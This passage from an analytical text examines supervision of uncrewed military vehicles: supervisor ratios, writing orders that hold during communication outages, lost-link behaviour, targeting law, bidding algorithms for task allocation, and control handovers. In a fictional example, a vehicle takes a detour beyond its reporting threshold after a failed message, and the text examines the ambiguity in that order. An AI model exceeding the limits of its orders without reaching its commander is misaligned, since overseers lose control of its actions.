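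Taranta and colleagues, who work for Northrop Grumman, say that a single user controlled 174 vehicles with their company's system at the same exercise. They are also frank about who else was involved, and list five roles:

- a commander, who sets the mission but doesn't direct the swarm
- an operator, who turns the mission into orders for the swarm
- a health engineer, who watches the network and deals with faults in individual vehicles
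- a field operations officer, who runs launches, recovery, repairs and safety
- field support staff, who do the physical work

The company's ratio of more than 150 vehicles to one person counts only the operator. With one person in each role, the ratio would be about 35 to one, and the actual ratio must have been lower because field support was a team. The health engineer matters most to the argument because that person took over the problems of individual vehicles, which increase with the number of vehicles.

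Raytheon has made a similar claim. Army Recognition's *Raytheon Intelligence & Space demonstrates drone swarm control solution in DARPA field exercise* (2022) reports that one operator controlled 130 real and 30 simulated drones in the exercise before the last. There is no particular reason to doubt that one person gave the orders in either case. But these are makers' accounts of their own systems, and anyone who used them to set staffing levels would hire far too few people.

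### Crews in service

Two people, a pilot and a sensor operator, normally control an MQ-9 Reaper in flight, and in split operations another crew launches and lands it. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs*, a 2007 chapter, described efforts to reverse this ratio so that one operator would control several aircraft, but the Reaper still has more operators than aircraft.

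Ukrainian crews that fly small drones by hand commonly have two to four people. One flies, another navigates or watches a second video feed, and somebody prepares the drones and batteries. A crew may use many drones in a day, but each pilot usually flies only one at a time.

The formula explains why one pilot flies one drone. A pilot who steers continuously can't neglect the drone at all, so NT is zero and the fan-out is one, regardless of skill. The formula doesn't account for the rest of the crew, who are there because navigating, watching and changing batteries are separate jobs. Software that steers the drones would let one pilot fly more of them, but someone would then have to change batteries more often.

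Plans for pairing crewed combat aircraft with uncrewed ones assign fewer vehicles to each person than the swarm makers claim one person can supervise. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then the US Air Force secretary, gave a planning figure of 1,000 uncrewed jets, two for each of 500 crewed fighters. That was a purchasing assumption and didn't rest on any measurement of how many jets a pilot could direct. The F-22 pilot who flew with the YFQ-44A directed only that one uncrewed jet.

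A fighter pilot has less attention to spare than a supervisor at a desk. Suppose flying takes up 60% of a pilot's time and her total workload should stay below 70%. That leaves 10% for two uncrewed jets, or 5% each. If each instruction takes 20 seconds, a jet must run for more than six minutes between instructions, over three times as long as the aircraft in the strait. Such a long interval is a good reason to give these jets broad instructions, but it is also a demanding standard for their software to meet.

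### Supervisors for the strait

Four vehicles per supervisor is a sensible starting point for the force in the strait. It allows for waiting, keeps supervisors well below the 70% ceiling, and is far fewer than the swarm makers claim one person can supervise. Six supervisors would be enough if they all sat in one room, but they are spread across sites, and a supervisor on the island can't easily help a ship when the links are down. Each site therefore needs enough supervisors for its own vehicles.

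| Site | Vehicles | Supervisors at four vehicles each | Supervisors at two vehicles each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 10 aircraft, including the pool of 8 | 3 | 5 |
| First ship | 2 aircraft, 3 boats | 2 | 3 |
| Second ship | 2 aircraft, 3 boats | 2 | 3 |
| Island | 2 aircraft, 2 boats | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 8 | 13 |

Dispersal therefore adds two supervisors to the six, because one site cannot use another's spare capacity. A boat may need attention less often than an aircraft, so a ship might manage with one supervisor for its five vehicles, but the force should measure that before relying on it.

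The table assumes that headquarters keeps supervising a pooled aircraft after lending it out, while the borrowing captain decides where it goes. If supervision moved with the aircraft, a ship that borrowed six would have 11 vehicles and need three supervisors, but it has only two. The drawback of supervising from headquarters is that it depends on a long-distance link, even when the aircraft is within sight of the ship.

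The last column shows a surge. If busier waters mean vehicles need attention every 60 seconds instead of every 120, and waiting stays at 20 seconds, the formula gives 2.5, so each supervisor can handle only two. In practice, waiting times would probably increase too. The force could leave some vehicles in harbour, but it most wants them at sea during a surge.

These posts also need staff day and night. If each person works 12 hours a day, in watches of a few hours, the eight posts need 16 people: six at headquarters, four on each ship and two on the island. This count excludes the people who launch, repair and refuel the vehicles.

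With 16 people, the force can fill all 13 posts in a surge by calling in those who are off watch, but not for long. At Fort Campbell, one commander was physically tired by the end of shifts longer than three hours, although sitting down would have helped. The island would be the first to have trouble keeping its posts filled, because both of its supervisors would be at their screens with nobody to relieve them.

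## Writing orders that hold when communications fail

Even when all eight supervisors in the strait are at their screens, some vehicles will get no answer. The links are down 30% of the time, so on average 3.6 of the 12 events in a calm hour, and 18 of the 60 in a surge, happen to a vehicle that can't reach anyone. Someone has already decided what the vehicle will do then, even if it was an engineer who chose the factory setting years ago.

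A human captain who loses contact falls back on the commander's intent. Software can do something similar only if it receives the intent in a form it can compare with its position, clock and sensor readings.

### Intent in seven fields

Suppose the commander wants to keep track of ships that go silent near the northern lane tonight, so that the coastguard can find them, and doesn't want to upset the neighbouring state. She could say just that to a captain. For an uncrewed boat, she or her staff must fill in something like this:

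| Field | Entry for the boat |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The coastguard can find any ship that stops broadcasting. Silent ships come first, then coverage of the lane, then photographs |
| Permitted tasks | Patrol, approach, follow, photograph, report |
| Area | The northern lane and two nautical miles on either side |
| Time limit | 20:00 to 06:00 |
| Forbidden actions | Enter the neighbour's waters, come within 500 metres of a ship, send the coastguard a name that no person has confirmed |
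| Conditions for asking | Before leaving an assigned post, or when two tasks conflict |
| Expiry | Permission to follow a particular ship ends after 30 minutes without contact |

The time limit ends the whole patrol, while the expiry ends one permission early because the facts behind it go out of date. A ship at 15 knots covers 2.5 nautical miles in ten minutes, so "the silent tanker near the buoy" may soon describe a different ship. An expiry also ends the permission if the commander wants to withdraw it but can't reach the boat.

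Software can check most of these fields by comparing numbers. The purpose is harder to check, because no sensor shows whether the coastguard could find a ship. A ranking of tasks has to replace it, and the ranking leaves out part of what the commander meant. So does the line on the chart that replaced the commander's wish not to upset the neighbours, because they might also object to a boat that circles their fishing fleet all night without crossing the line.

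*Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) treats the time it takes to fill in the fields as an advantage. It compares such orders to advance care directives, in which patients settle what doctors should do once the patients can no longer choose for themselves. An "advance control directive" would let a commander authorise a machine's future actions after proper thought, including rehearsals in simulation. The simulation would slow down systems that act too fast for people to follow and speed up those that spend long periods crossing an empty ocean. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a doctor may notice that a patient's directive doesn't fit the case. A commander can't count on a boat to notice that, so she has to write down what would make her order obsolete.

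### Plays, rules and plain language

There are several ways to get an order like this into a machine, and they go wrong differently.

A menu consists of actions prepared beforehand. *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (2016) describes a "playbook" from which a person picks a play, a ready-made plan of coordinated actions, adjusts a few values and tells the robots to carry it out. Crews can rehearse the plays and learn what each one looks like. The typical error is to pick the nearest play when none fits. For example, "follow at one mile" is the wrong play for a tanker that has gone silent because its engine room is on fire, but it may be the best on the list. A supervisor with a working link can drop the play and steer the boat himself, but without a link the boat will keep following the burning tanker.

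Formal rules specify what must always be true, or must become true within a certain time, and leave the software free to do anything that complies. Planning software can check a route against these rules before launch. But a rule requires only what its author wrote. Under "be within a mile of any silent ship within 20 minutes", a boat that arrives in the 19th minute and leaves in the 20th has complied, although the commander meant it to stay.

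People are bad at noticing such mistakes. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people sets of formal rules for a game of capture the flag and asked whether the rules guaranteed a win. Participants could answer yes, no because the rules allowed a loss, or no because no plan could satisfy them. They were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. They leaned towards approval, so they recognised most of the sound rules but missed most of the ones that allowed a loss. Participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better but were especially prone to overconfidence. Rewriting the formulas as English text or decision trees made no significant difference.

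Most of these people were new to such rules, and an officer who used them every day might do better. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) gives reason to doubt this, since it concerns misunderstandings among people with training. The tendency to approve is also a bigger problem than the average suggests, because a commander who checks an order usually expects it to be right. She would probably learn more by watching a simulated boat follow the rules than by reading them.

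The newest method lets the commander speak or type normally while a language model turns her words into fields. *From Intent to Infrastructure* (2026) gives an example from communications networks, in which a request asks for drones to detect vehicles in a small area and relay video to rescue workers. The model adds "tracking" to its list of tasks, though the request doesn't mention it, and also has to settle whether sensing or communication comes first. Language models typically err by making plausible additions like these. Adding "tracking" looks harmless in a network, but a boat that tracks a ship when its commander only wanted it detected may end up far from its post.

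*OrbitTAMP* (2026), a paper on spacecraft, guards against such additions by telling the model to fill in only what the order explicitly supports and leave the rest blank, because later planning stages keep whatever the model has entered. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026) maps spoken orders to a list of 13 actions. Its software labels unclear orders as unknown and rejects any action that the drone can't perform in its present state, such as landing when it isn't flying. Neither safeguard catches an order that the model confidently misreads. A blank helps only while somebody can still fill it in, so the boat has to report it before leaving harbour.

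The methods work best together. The commander speaks, a language model fills in the fields, and the commander reviews and confirms them before launch. Prepared plays then carry out the tasks, while a few formal rules enforce the boundary and block forbidden actions whichever play is running.

### A fallen tree and a failed message

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace constant supervision with orders that hold when communications fail. They argue that the usual demand for "meaningful human control" assumes someone can watch a machine and step in, which an enemy can prevent by jamming the link. They propose that a person set the purpose and limits and the machine work within them.

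In a fictional example, a wounded soldier lies unconscious, and aircraft can't reach him because of air defences. His commander gives an uncrewed ground vehicle a spoken order to take him to surgery, and chooses a partly covered route over a faster, exposed one and a slower, hidden one. The vehicle is to put concealment before speed. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5% to the journey time, it must notify the commander and make a recommendation.

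The vehicle slows down because it is raising dust. The slower speed adds 2% to 3%, and the commander agrees to it. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and a detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, which doesn't get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the news partway through the detour and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues compare this to what a good human subordinate would do. Driving on was surely right with a dying man on board, but it is hard to tell whether the order allowed it. "Notify me with a recommendation" could mean "tell me and carry on" or "wait for my answer", and the commander didn't say what to do if a message failed. It is also unclear whether the 5% includes the delay from the dust, which would bring the total to 9% or 10%. On a 40-minute journey, that would be a delay of nearly four minutes against a limit of two.

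The commander's later approval doesn't settle this. If the detour had led into an ambush, an inquiry would have asked who permitted it, and the commander and the vehicle's maker could each have read the order in their own favour. Every instruction to ask the commander should also say what to do if the commander can't be reached. Here, one more sentence would have prevented the argument: "If you can't reach me within a minute, take any detour of up to 15%."

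Hepworth and colleagues also use the story to revise Bunker's 2020 assessment of which principles of mission command apply to machines. Bunker answered "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative, and "no" for mutual trust. Hepworth and colleagues change the first four answers to "yes", with qualifications on two, and keep the "no". A fictional vehicle can't support that change, because whoever writes the story decides what the vehicle does. Hepworth and colleagues are more cautious elsewhere, accepting that a real vehicle would need the intent in a machine-readable form and that nobody has yet defined a machine's understanding, let alone measured it.

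### Building the limits into the software

Other writers would go further and build the commander's intent into the software. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that human approval at the end of a process comes too late, because software has already determined which options the person sees. In the strait, a supervisor who confirms a tanker's name never sees the ships that the aircraft didn't photograph. This is a good point, and it would hold even with better communications links.

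An article in Breaking Defense proposes encoding the commander's intent as constraints and weights that stay in force throughout an operation. The method borrows from the mathematics of signals, treating intent, policy and long-term goals as low frequencies because they change slowly, and reactions to local events as high frequencies. A weighting function, *W(f)*, preserves the low frequencies and turns the high ones up or down to suit the situation, as an equaliser adjusts the bass and treble of a recording.

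This suits a force with poor links because a boat can apply weights stored on board without radio contact. Prohibitions, however, have to be absolute rules outside the weighting. If staying out of the neighbour's waters is one weight among several, a sufficiently suspicious tanker will outweigh it. The proposal allows for such rules because it includes constraints as well as weights. But it also treats authority as a graded influence spread between people and machines, and responsibility for the boat can't be spread the way influence can.

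The essay reports no trial, and its mathematics is closer to a metaphor than a design. The text uses *S(f)* for the behaviour that results from the weighting, but a figure caption uses it for the supervisor's constraints. Annett and Giordano's most useful suggestion is that responsibility extends to whoever configures the software. If engineers choose the weights before a boat reaches the force, the commander should see and approve them as she would any order she signs.

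### What nobody wrote down

An uncrewed boat is following a silent tanker when it passes a capsized fishing boat with two men clinging to the hull, a situation its order doesn't cover. A human captain would stop, or at least call for help, and no commander would think to include that in an order. Sceptics about machine subordinates think intent consists mainly of such unstated purposes, which a trained officer shares but software lacks unless someone has put them in.

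The objection is correct for software that matches events to a list. It is weaker for language models, because their training covers much of what people usually want, and a good one would very probably flag the two men. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, says he knows from experience that AI agents can receive a commander's intent. As a hobby, he has used dozens of them at home to buy underpriced computer hardware before scalpers get it. They keep working when they can't reach him, but a bad purchase costs him only money.

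Nichols also describes how uneven the models' performance is. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, yet failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander who has seen a lieutenant do something difficult can usually trust him with something easy, but she can't assume the same about a machine with this record.

Human subordinates also misread orders, so software should be judged by comparing its error rate with theirs. A force could write down 200 situations that an order doesn't cover, ask the commander what she would want in each, and count how often her officers and the software give the same answer. If the officers agree with her 98% of the time and the software 95%, the software's error rate is three percentage points higher. Research is some way from making this comparison, as Hepworth and colleagues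 note that studies of shared understanding have so far measured only the humans' understanding.

Even a good result would answer only part of the objection, because the test can include only situations that somebody thought of. A captain who misreads an order affects one ship, but a misreading by shared software could affect all eight boats on the same night. The commander can limit the damage with a default for anything the order doesn't cover: stay safe, do nothing that is hard to undo, and report when possible. That default doesn't ensure that a boat will help the two men in the water, so every boat's order needs a separate line about people in distress.

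### The formation that scatters

An order can also fail because the situation it describes no longer exists. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of armed drones against a particular formation of tanks, which reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has broken up to seek cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may search for the individual tanks.

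Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a selected group of targets can't be a whole class or type of target. "Those tanks" and "tanks in that valley" mean the same vehicles while a tank formation stays together, but they may not once it scatters. A tank that drives at 30 kilometres an hour for 20 minutes can be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of more than 300 square kilometres that may also contain tanks nobody selected. Software that searches this area for anything resembling a tank is searching for a type of target rather than the selected group.

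The commander weighed the risk to civilians for a formation in one place, and some of the tanks may now be among houses. The permission could arguably still stand, because the commander chose these tanks, they are still military targets, and human pilots might well have permission to pursue them one by one. But a pilot would be expected to verify each tank and to notice if one had stopped beside a school.

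The permission should therefore cover, at most, tanks that the drones or another sensor have kept in view since a person selected them, and only where the commander's assessment still fits the surroundings. In all other cases the permission has lapsed, and a weapon that can't consult an operator has to break off its attack. A Just Security article calls for the Pentagon to clarify how tightly bound a target group must be. Until the Pentagon does, a commander can define the group in her order and state what happens if it splits.

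The same problem arises in surveillance, with less at stake. Suppose an aircraft is following three tankers that left an anchorage together and then separated. Following the wrong ship does little harm beyond wasting fuel, so the aircraft can keep looking for all three. Its report should distinguish a ship it has kept in view from one it lost and then identified by its appearance, because the coastguard may board a ship based on that report.

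### Return, hold or carry on

A vehicle's lost-link behaviour is what it is set to do when it can no longer reach its supervisor. If outages in the strait last ten minutes on average, links that are up 70% of the time give a vehicle about 23 minutes of contact between outages. A two-hour patrol would then include three or four outages.

| Behaviour | Main cost in the strait | Where it makes sense |
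|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Patrols end after about 23 minutes on average, and a jammer can send the whole force home | The vehicle is damaged, low on fuel or unable to fix its position |
| Hold position | 36 minutes of a two-hour patrol go to waste, and ships get away | Outages are short and there is room to wait safely |
| Continue unchanged | Nobody can correct a mistake or withdraw a permission | The worst likely result is wasted fuel |
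| Continue with fewer permissions | The vehicle misses some opportunities, and people have two sets of permissions to remember | Most patrols |

Another drawback of holding is that a vehicle inside a jammed area may wait without contact until the jamming stops or its fuel runs low.

Continuing with fewer permissions is the best default for this force. A boat out of contact would go on patrolling, following and photographing, but it couldn't pass on a ship's name or extend its area. However, a supervisor might expect one set of permissions while the boat is using the other. To avoid the worst of this confusion, the boat reports every few seconds, headquarters acknowledges each report, and the boat gives up the extra permissions after a minute without an acknowledgement. If headquarters has received no reports for over a minute, it has sent no acknowledgements either, so the supervisor knows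 that the boat has given up the extra permissions.

The behaviours can also run in sequence. When the permission to follow a ship expires, the boat could go to the last place where it had contact, and then home when it reaches its fuel reserve. In the simplest model of random outages that last ten minutes on average, about one in 20 lasts longer than 30 minutes, and more than one in three lasts longer than ten. A 30-minute expiry would therefore rarely interrupt the boat's work, but a ten-minute expiry often would, so it is justified only for permissions that go out of date quickly.

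In Ukraine, where jamming is severe, drones now perform functions on board that once depended on an operator's signal. Just Security reports that in Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the final targets, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing contact. It also cites Ukrainian intelligence on the V2U, a Russian drone that can reportedly choose targets without an operator. That account deserves some caution because Ukraine is describing its enemy's weapon.

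Software that selects a target needs much wider permission than software that keeps steering towards a target a person selected. Jamming gives engineers a reason to install either kind, and a single update could contain both, so a commander should find out exactly which functions keep working when the link drops.

### When to ask and when to act

Asking a person usually reduces errors but takes time. A simple rule compares the two:

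*act alone if (machine's error rate − person's error rate) × loss from an error < cost of waiting*

If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, a person is wrong 2% of the time, and an error does 100 units of harm, then letting the machine act alone adds 0.03 × 100 = 3 units of harm on average. The machine should act alone if waiting for a person would do more than 3 units of harm, and otherwise refer the decision to the person.

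Suppose a sensor boat is at its post when a tanker goes silent some miles away, and the boat could leave to investigate. A wrong decision, either leaving for a false alarm or ignoring a real one, is as bad as losing 100 minutes of watching. Each minute spent waiting for an answer is as bad as losing one, since the tanker sails on unwatched. The boat should act alone if it expects to wait more than three minutes.

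- In a calm hour with a working link, the commander needs 90 seconds, so the boat should ask.
- During an outage, the average wait is ten minutes, so it should act.
- In a surge, the answer can be to act even when the link works. If all 60 events go to the commander, the backlog after an hour means a wait of half an hour. If only 15 of them do, an answer takes about two minutes on average, and the boat should ask.

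Waiting a little for the link to come back helps the boat only if the length of an outage so far indicates how much longer it will last. If a passing ship blocks the signal for a few seconds and jamming blocks it for an hour, an outage that has lasted a minute is probably a long one, so the boat should wait a minute and then act.

The result depends heavily on the error rates, which usually come from trials in good conditions. Jamming can disrupt satellite navigation as well as communications. If that raises the machine's error rate to 15%, the threshold rises to 13 minutes, and an average outage no longer justifies acting alone. The rule also treats each boat separately, but a decoy that fools one may fool all eight. If they all leave their posts, the loss is far more than eight times 100. The commander can prevent all eight from leaving by naming beforehand the two boats that may leave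 without asking.

The law removes some decisions from this calculation. Planners still have a duty to verify targets even when waiting would hurt the operation, and a weapon must not go beyond its intended time and area on its own, even when the opportunity is good. Until 2023, Pentagon policy expressly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets after losing contact. The current directive omits that passage, but a weapon designed to select new targets after losing contact would normally need the senior review for autonomous weapons.

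Under the law of the sea, a vessel that gathers information to the prejudice of a coastal state's security is not in innocent passage. The orders for the force in the strait should therefore forbid boats from entering the neighbour's territorial waters to take photographs, however valuable. They should also forbid breaking the collision rules. Both prohibitions should hold whatever the consequences of waiting. The commander should also forbid boats from making decisions that the law leaves open but that she has reserved for people, such as passing a ship's name to a warship.

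### Orders for the 18 events

In a surge, 18 events an hour arise while vehicles are out of contact. If people keep a quarter of the decisions, four or five of those events need a person who can't be reached. For each kind of reserved decision, the order must specify what the vehicle does until a person can decide.

| Event | With a link | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| A silent ship needs a name | A supervisor confirms one of the software's proposals | The vehicle stays with the ship, stores its pictures and sends no name |
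| A suspicious ship heads for the neighbour's waters | The commander decides whether to contact the coastguard or the neighbour | The vehicle stops at the line and records the ship's course and speed |
| An aircraft runs low on fuel while following a ship | The commander sends a replacement or lets the ship go | The aircraft leaves at its fuel reserve and reports the ship's last position when it can |

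The order must also cover late answers. A boat might ask whether it may follow a tanker, lose contact, and receive a yes 20 minutes later, when it is beside a different ship. Each question therefore needs a number and an expiry time. If jamming cuts off the whole force for 20 minutes during a surge, about five reserved decisions will reach the commander together when it ends. She should see the expiry times too, so that she can tell which decisions still matter.

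Orders are harder to write for two vehicles converging on one contact. If each has an order to investigate, both will go, and if each has an order to give way, neither will. Their orders have to fit together, and the vehicles may need to exchange messages when neither can reach headquarters.

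## Coordinating vehicles across dispersed units

When two boats converge on the same tanker, the force needs a way to decide which one goes. A planner, usually software at headquarters, can collect reports from every vehicle and assign every task. Alternatively, the vehicles can exchange messages and divide the tasks among themselves.

Planning software can compare whole assignments, so it can give one boat its second-best task if that leaves a better task for another. Standard methods find the best assignment for 24 vehicles almost instantly when each vehicle takes one task. The number of possible plans grows rapidly if each vehicle takes a series of tasks. A single boat can visit ten areas in more than 3.6 million orders, so the software often produces a good plan that may not be the best one.

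### How vehicles bid for tasks

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) sets out the consensus-based bundle algorithm, one of the best-known ways to assign tasks without a central planner. *Consensus-based auctions for decentralized task assignment* (Brunet, 2008) had already presented this family of algorithms for vehicles that search for and track objects, as the force in the strait does.

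A bundle is the list of tasks a vehicle currently plans to do. Each vehicle also records the highest bid it has received for each task and which vehicle made it.

1. The vehicle works out how much each task would add to the value of its bundle, allowing for the extra travel. It skips any task for which another vehicle has bid more, adds the most valuable of the rest and records its bid. It repeats this until its bundle is full or it can't outbid anyone.
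2. It exchanges records with its neighbours, the vehicles within radio range. For each task, both sides keep the higher bid and the name of the bidder.
3. A vehicle that has lost a task releases it. It also releases every task it added later, because it calculated their value on the assumption that it would do the lost one. A boat may have bid for area 3 only because it expected to pass it on the way back from area 1.
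4. The vehicles bid again for whatever is open, and stop when no record changes.

Neighbours pass bids on, so a boat doesn't need a link to headquarters, or to every other boat.

### Two craft and two areas

Suppose craft A and craft B each have enough fuel to search one area. They value the areas as follows:

| | Area 1 | Area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Craft A | 10 | 9 |
| Craft B | 9 | 2 |

Area 1 is worth more than area 2 to both craft, so A bids 10 for it and B bids 9. They compare bids, and B takes area 2 instead. The force gains 10 + 2 = 12. The best assignment sends A to area 2 and B to area 1, which yields 9 + 9 = 18. A gains one point by taking area 1 instead of area 2, but B loses seven. The craft can't work this out from the bids for area 1, because those bids don't include the value of area 2 to either craft.

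If the two craft can't communicate, both go to area 1. The second search adds nothing, so the force gains only 10.

Bidding usually falls short of the best assignment by less than the example suggests. If the four values are random numbers between 0 and 10, the best assignment is worth 12.3 on average, bidding yields 12.0, and two craft that can't communicate get 10.7. For two craft, exchanging bids therefore matters more than finding the perfect assignment.

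A plan made before launch avoids both losses. If headquarters has already told A to search area 2 and B to search area 1, they gain all 18 without using their radios. But the plan can't account for a tanker that goes silent after they leave.

### Why at least half, and when

Choi and colleagues prove that the algorithm achieves at least half the value of the best possible assignment. In the simple case where each craft takes one area, each winning bid rules out at most two pairings from the best assignment, one involving the winning craft and one involving the area it took. Neither pairing can be worth more than the winning bid, or it would have won first. In the example, A's bid of 10 rules out two pairings worth 9 each. The worst case occurs if A values both areas at 10, while B values area 1 at 10 and area 2 at nothing. If A wins the tie for area 1, the force gains 10 when it could have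 gained 20.

The guarantee holds only if tasks have diminishing returns, meaning that taking one task never makes another more valuable to the same vehicle. Searching two areas usually meets this condition, but photographing both sides of a tanker may not, because the second picture could be what makes the first useful. The vehicles must also calculate their bids from the same accurate information and stay connected, directly or through others, until the bids settle. Even then, the guarantee applies only to the values entered into the software, so if those misrepresent what the commander wants, a plan that achieves half of the best total may be of very little use to her.

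The two craft that couldn't communicate were lucky to get 10 out of 18. If ten such craft all preferred the same area, they could end up with a tenth of what they might have gained.

Later versions of the bidding method relax some of its conditions. In the original, vehicles bid and compare bids in synchronised rounds, which is awkward when messages arrive late. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) adapts the method to vehicles that send messages at different times. *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions* (Whitten, Choi and colleagues) handles tasks that depend on one another. If two aircraft must take opposite sides of a tanker, an optimistic bidder takes one side on the assumption that another aircraft will take the other, and risks a wasted trip. A pessimistic bidder waits until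 another aircraft has taken a side, so if every aircraft is pessimistic, none goes.

### Message traffic and lost nodes

Suppose all 24 vehicles in the strait are at sea or in the air and have ten areas to divide. A planner can assign the areas with 48 messages, receiving one report from each vehicle and sending each one an assignment. With bidding, each vehicle broadcasts its records in every round. Choi and colleagues show that in a fixed network the number of rounds can't exceed the number of tasks times the number of hops a message needs to cross the network. With three hops, that is up to 30 rounds and 720 broadcasts. Most auctions would end much sooner, but every broadcast gives an opponent another chance to locate the sender.

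Some alternatives to auctions require less communication. In a token system, each task is a token that a vehicle either keeps or passes on. Godoy and Gini, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, cite a comparison in which auctions produced better results than tokens but required more communication.

| | One planner | Vehicles that bid |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the assignment | Best or close to it, if the planner's information is current | At least half the best under the conditions above, and usually closer |
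| Messages for 24 vehicles and ten areas | 48, over long-distance links | Up to 720, mostly over short links |
| If a vehicle is lost | The planner reassigns its tasks | Its bids stand until the others delete them |
| If headquarters is lost | Nobody assigns new tasks until a standby takes over | The vehicles can go on dividing tasks |

Bidding systems have no central point of failure, but losing a vehicle can still leave its area unsearched. If a boat wins area 4 and then sinks, its neighbours still have its winning bid on record, so none of them goes there. The software can delete the bids of any boat that has been silent for two minutes. But communication outages in the strait last ten minutes on average, so most silent boats are still working, and a second boat would often be sent to an area that is already being searched. A longer limit wastes less effort but leaves a sunken boat's area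 empty for longer. For a routine search, 10 or 15 minutes is probably a reasonable compromise.

### One tanker, two tracks

Planners and bidders depend on the shared picture, a map of ships and vehicles that each site updates with reports from the others. For each object on the map, the software keeps a record, called a track, of what the object is and where it has been.

Tracks go out of date when vehicles lose contact. At any moment about seven of the 24 vehicles are out of contact, and in the simplest model of random outages their last reports are ten minutes old on average. If the map shows old and current positions in the same way, a supervisor will sometimes send an aircraft to empty water. A circle that grows with the age of the report would at least show how much sea the aircraft has to search.

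The same ship can also appear twice. Suppose an aircraft photographs a tanker at 21:00 and a boat picks it up on radar at 21:04. At 15 knots the tanker has moved a nautical mile, so software that merges only reports within half a mile of each other creates two tracks. If the software merges all reports within two miles, it combines two tankers sailing a mile apart into one track. A better method is to move the older report forward along the ship's course before comparing the two reports, though this fails if the ship has turned.

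Duplicate tracks can cause the bundle algorithm to send two vehicles to one target. Choi and colleagues show that vehicles reach an assignment without conflicts even when their information differs, because they only need to agree on the highest bids. A conflict here means two vehicles holding the same task. A tanker with two tracks counts as two tasks, so two boats go to it and the software detects no conflict.

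Evidence can also be duplicated. Suppose an aircraft's software estimates a 70% chance that a ship is the missing tanker and sends this report to the island and the first ship. The island then forwards the report to the first ship under its own name. If the ship's software began with even odds and treats the two reports as independent, it squares the odds of 7 to 3 and gets 84%. A third copy raises the figure to 93%, even though all three reports come from the same picture. Every report should therefore include the identity of the original sensor and the time of the observation, so that the software can discard copies.

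Sites that lose contact also end up with different versions of the operating picture. At 21:10 the island officer, who is cut off, recognises a silent ship as a local ferry with a broken transmitter. Headquarters still lists it as suspicious and sends an aircraft. When the link returns, the software has to combine the two versions. If it keeps only the latest entry, a routine position update from headquarters at 21:12 will erase the officer's identification. The software should merge position and identity separately, and show both sites any identity they disagree on.

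### Sharing an aircraft between stations

A captain who borrows an aircraft may not need to take over its controls. STANAG 4586, a NATO standard for the messages between control stations and uncrewed aircraft, defines five levels of interoperability based on how much a station can do with a particular aircraft.

| Level | What the station can do | Example in the strait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the aircraft's data through somebody else | Headquarters forwards pictures to a ship |
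| 2 | Receive the data directly from the aircraft | The ship receives the video itself |
| 3 | Also control the camera or other payload | The ship points the camera at a tanker's stern |
| 4 | Also control the flight, except launch and recovery | The ship steers the aircraft around the tanker |
| 5 | Control everything, including launch and recovery | The island launches the aircraft and lands it |

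Headquarters in the strait keeps supervising pooled aircraft after lending them out, so most borrowers need only Level 3 control, which lets the captain point the camera herself while asking headquarters for a route. If the ship is also capable of Level 4 control, it can take over an aircraft within sight when the long-distance link fails.

The standard allows a manufacturer to supply a module that translates common messages into the aircraft's own. It also permits private messages for functions specific to one aircraft. Two systems can therefore both comply with the standard, yet an operator of one may be unable to use a function of the other's camera.

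The standard was written for an operator directing an aircraft from a station, and newer standards cover other connections. JAUS, a family of standards from the engineering body SAE, defines messages for several kinds of uncrewed vehicle and is common in ground robots. NATO has been developing STANAG 4817 for stations that control vehicles in the air, on land and at sea, which better suits a force with both aircraft and boats.

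The US military has put much of its recent effort into separating the software from the vehicle. Shield AI (2025), which makes the autonomy software Hivemind, describes the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) as a Defense Department framework for interoperability between autonomous platforms. When the Air Force gave the company a production contract in June, Shield AI (2026) said that A-GRA lets the service upgrade mission software independently of the aircraft. This makes it easier to replace a supplier. An allied ship would still need a common link, matching messages and the right encryption keys to steer the aircraft, so A-GRA adds to STANAG 4586 more than it replaces it.

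The Pentagon's new office for unmanned systems may make it easier to coordinate vehicles across units. Hegseth's June memo directs the office to set and enforce joint standards for interoperability and open architecture, MeriTalk reported. Common standards would help the US services work together, but allies would have to adopt them too.

### Two controllers or none

Suppose the island hands a boat over to the first ship. The island offers control, the ship connects to the boat and checks its position, fuel and settings, and the boat then switches to the ship and confirms the switch to both the island and the ship. The handover needs both of the boat's links, which are up together only about half the time. Even if both are up at the start, one will drop during about one in 12 one-minute handovers.

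If an uncrewed boat switches from an island station's control to a ship's but its confirmation doesn't reach the island, the island officer still believes he has control. If the boat accepts orders from either station, it may then follow conflicting ones. The opposite fault occurs if the island gives up control first and the ship's request to take over never arrives. Each site then believes the other controls the boat, and nobody responds when it needs help.

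When one station hands control of a boat to another, extra confirmations can't guarantee that both agree on who has control, because whoever sends the last message can't be sure it has arrived. The boat itself should therefore hold the record of who controls it. Every handover gets a number, and the boat follows orders only from the station with the latest number it has accepted. It rejects orders from the other station and sends back the current number. An officer at one station may be wrong about who has control for a few minutes, but the boat never follows orders from both stations at once.

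The island keeps control until the boat confirms the switch to the ship, which reduces the risk of leaving the boat without a controller. If the island's link fails before then, the boat falls back on its lost-link behaviour, and the ship needs advance permission to take control after, say, a minute without a controller.

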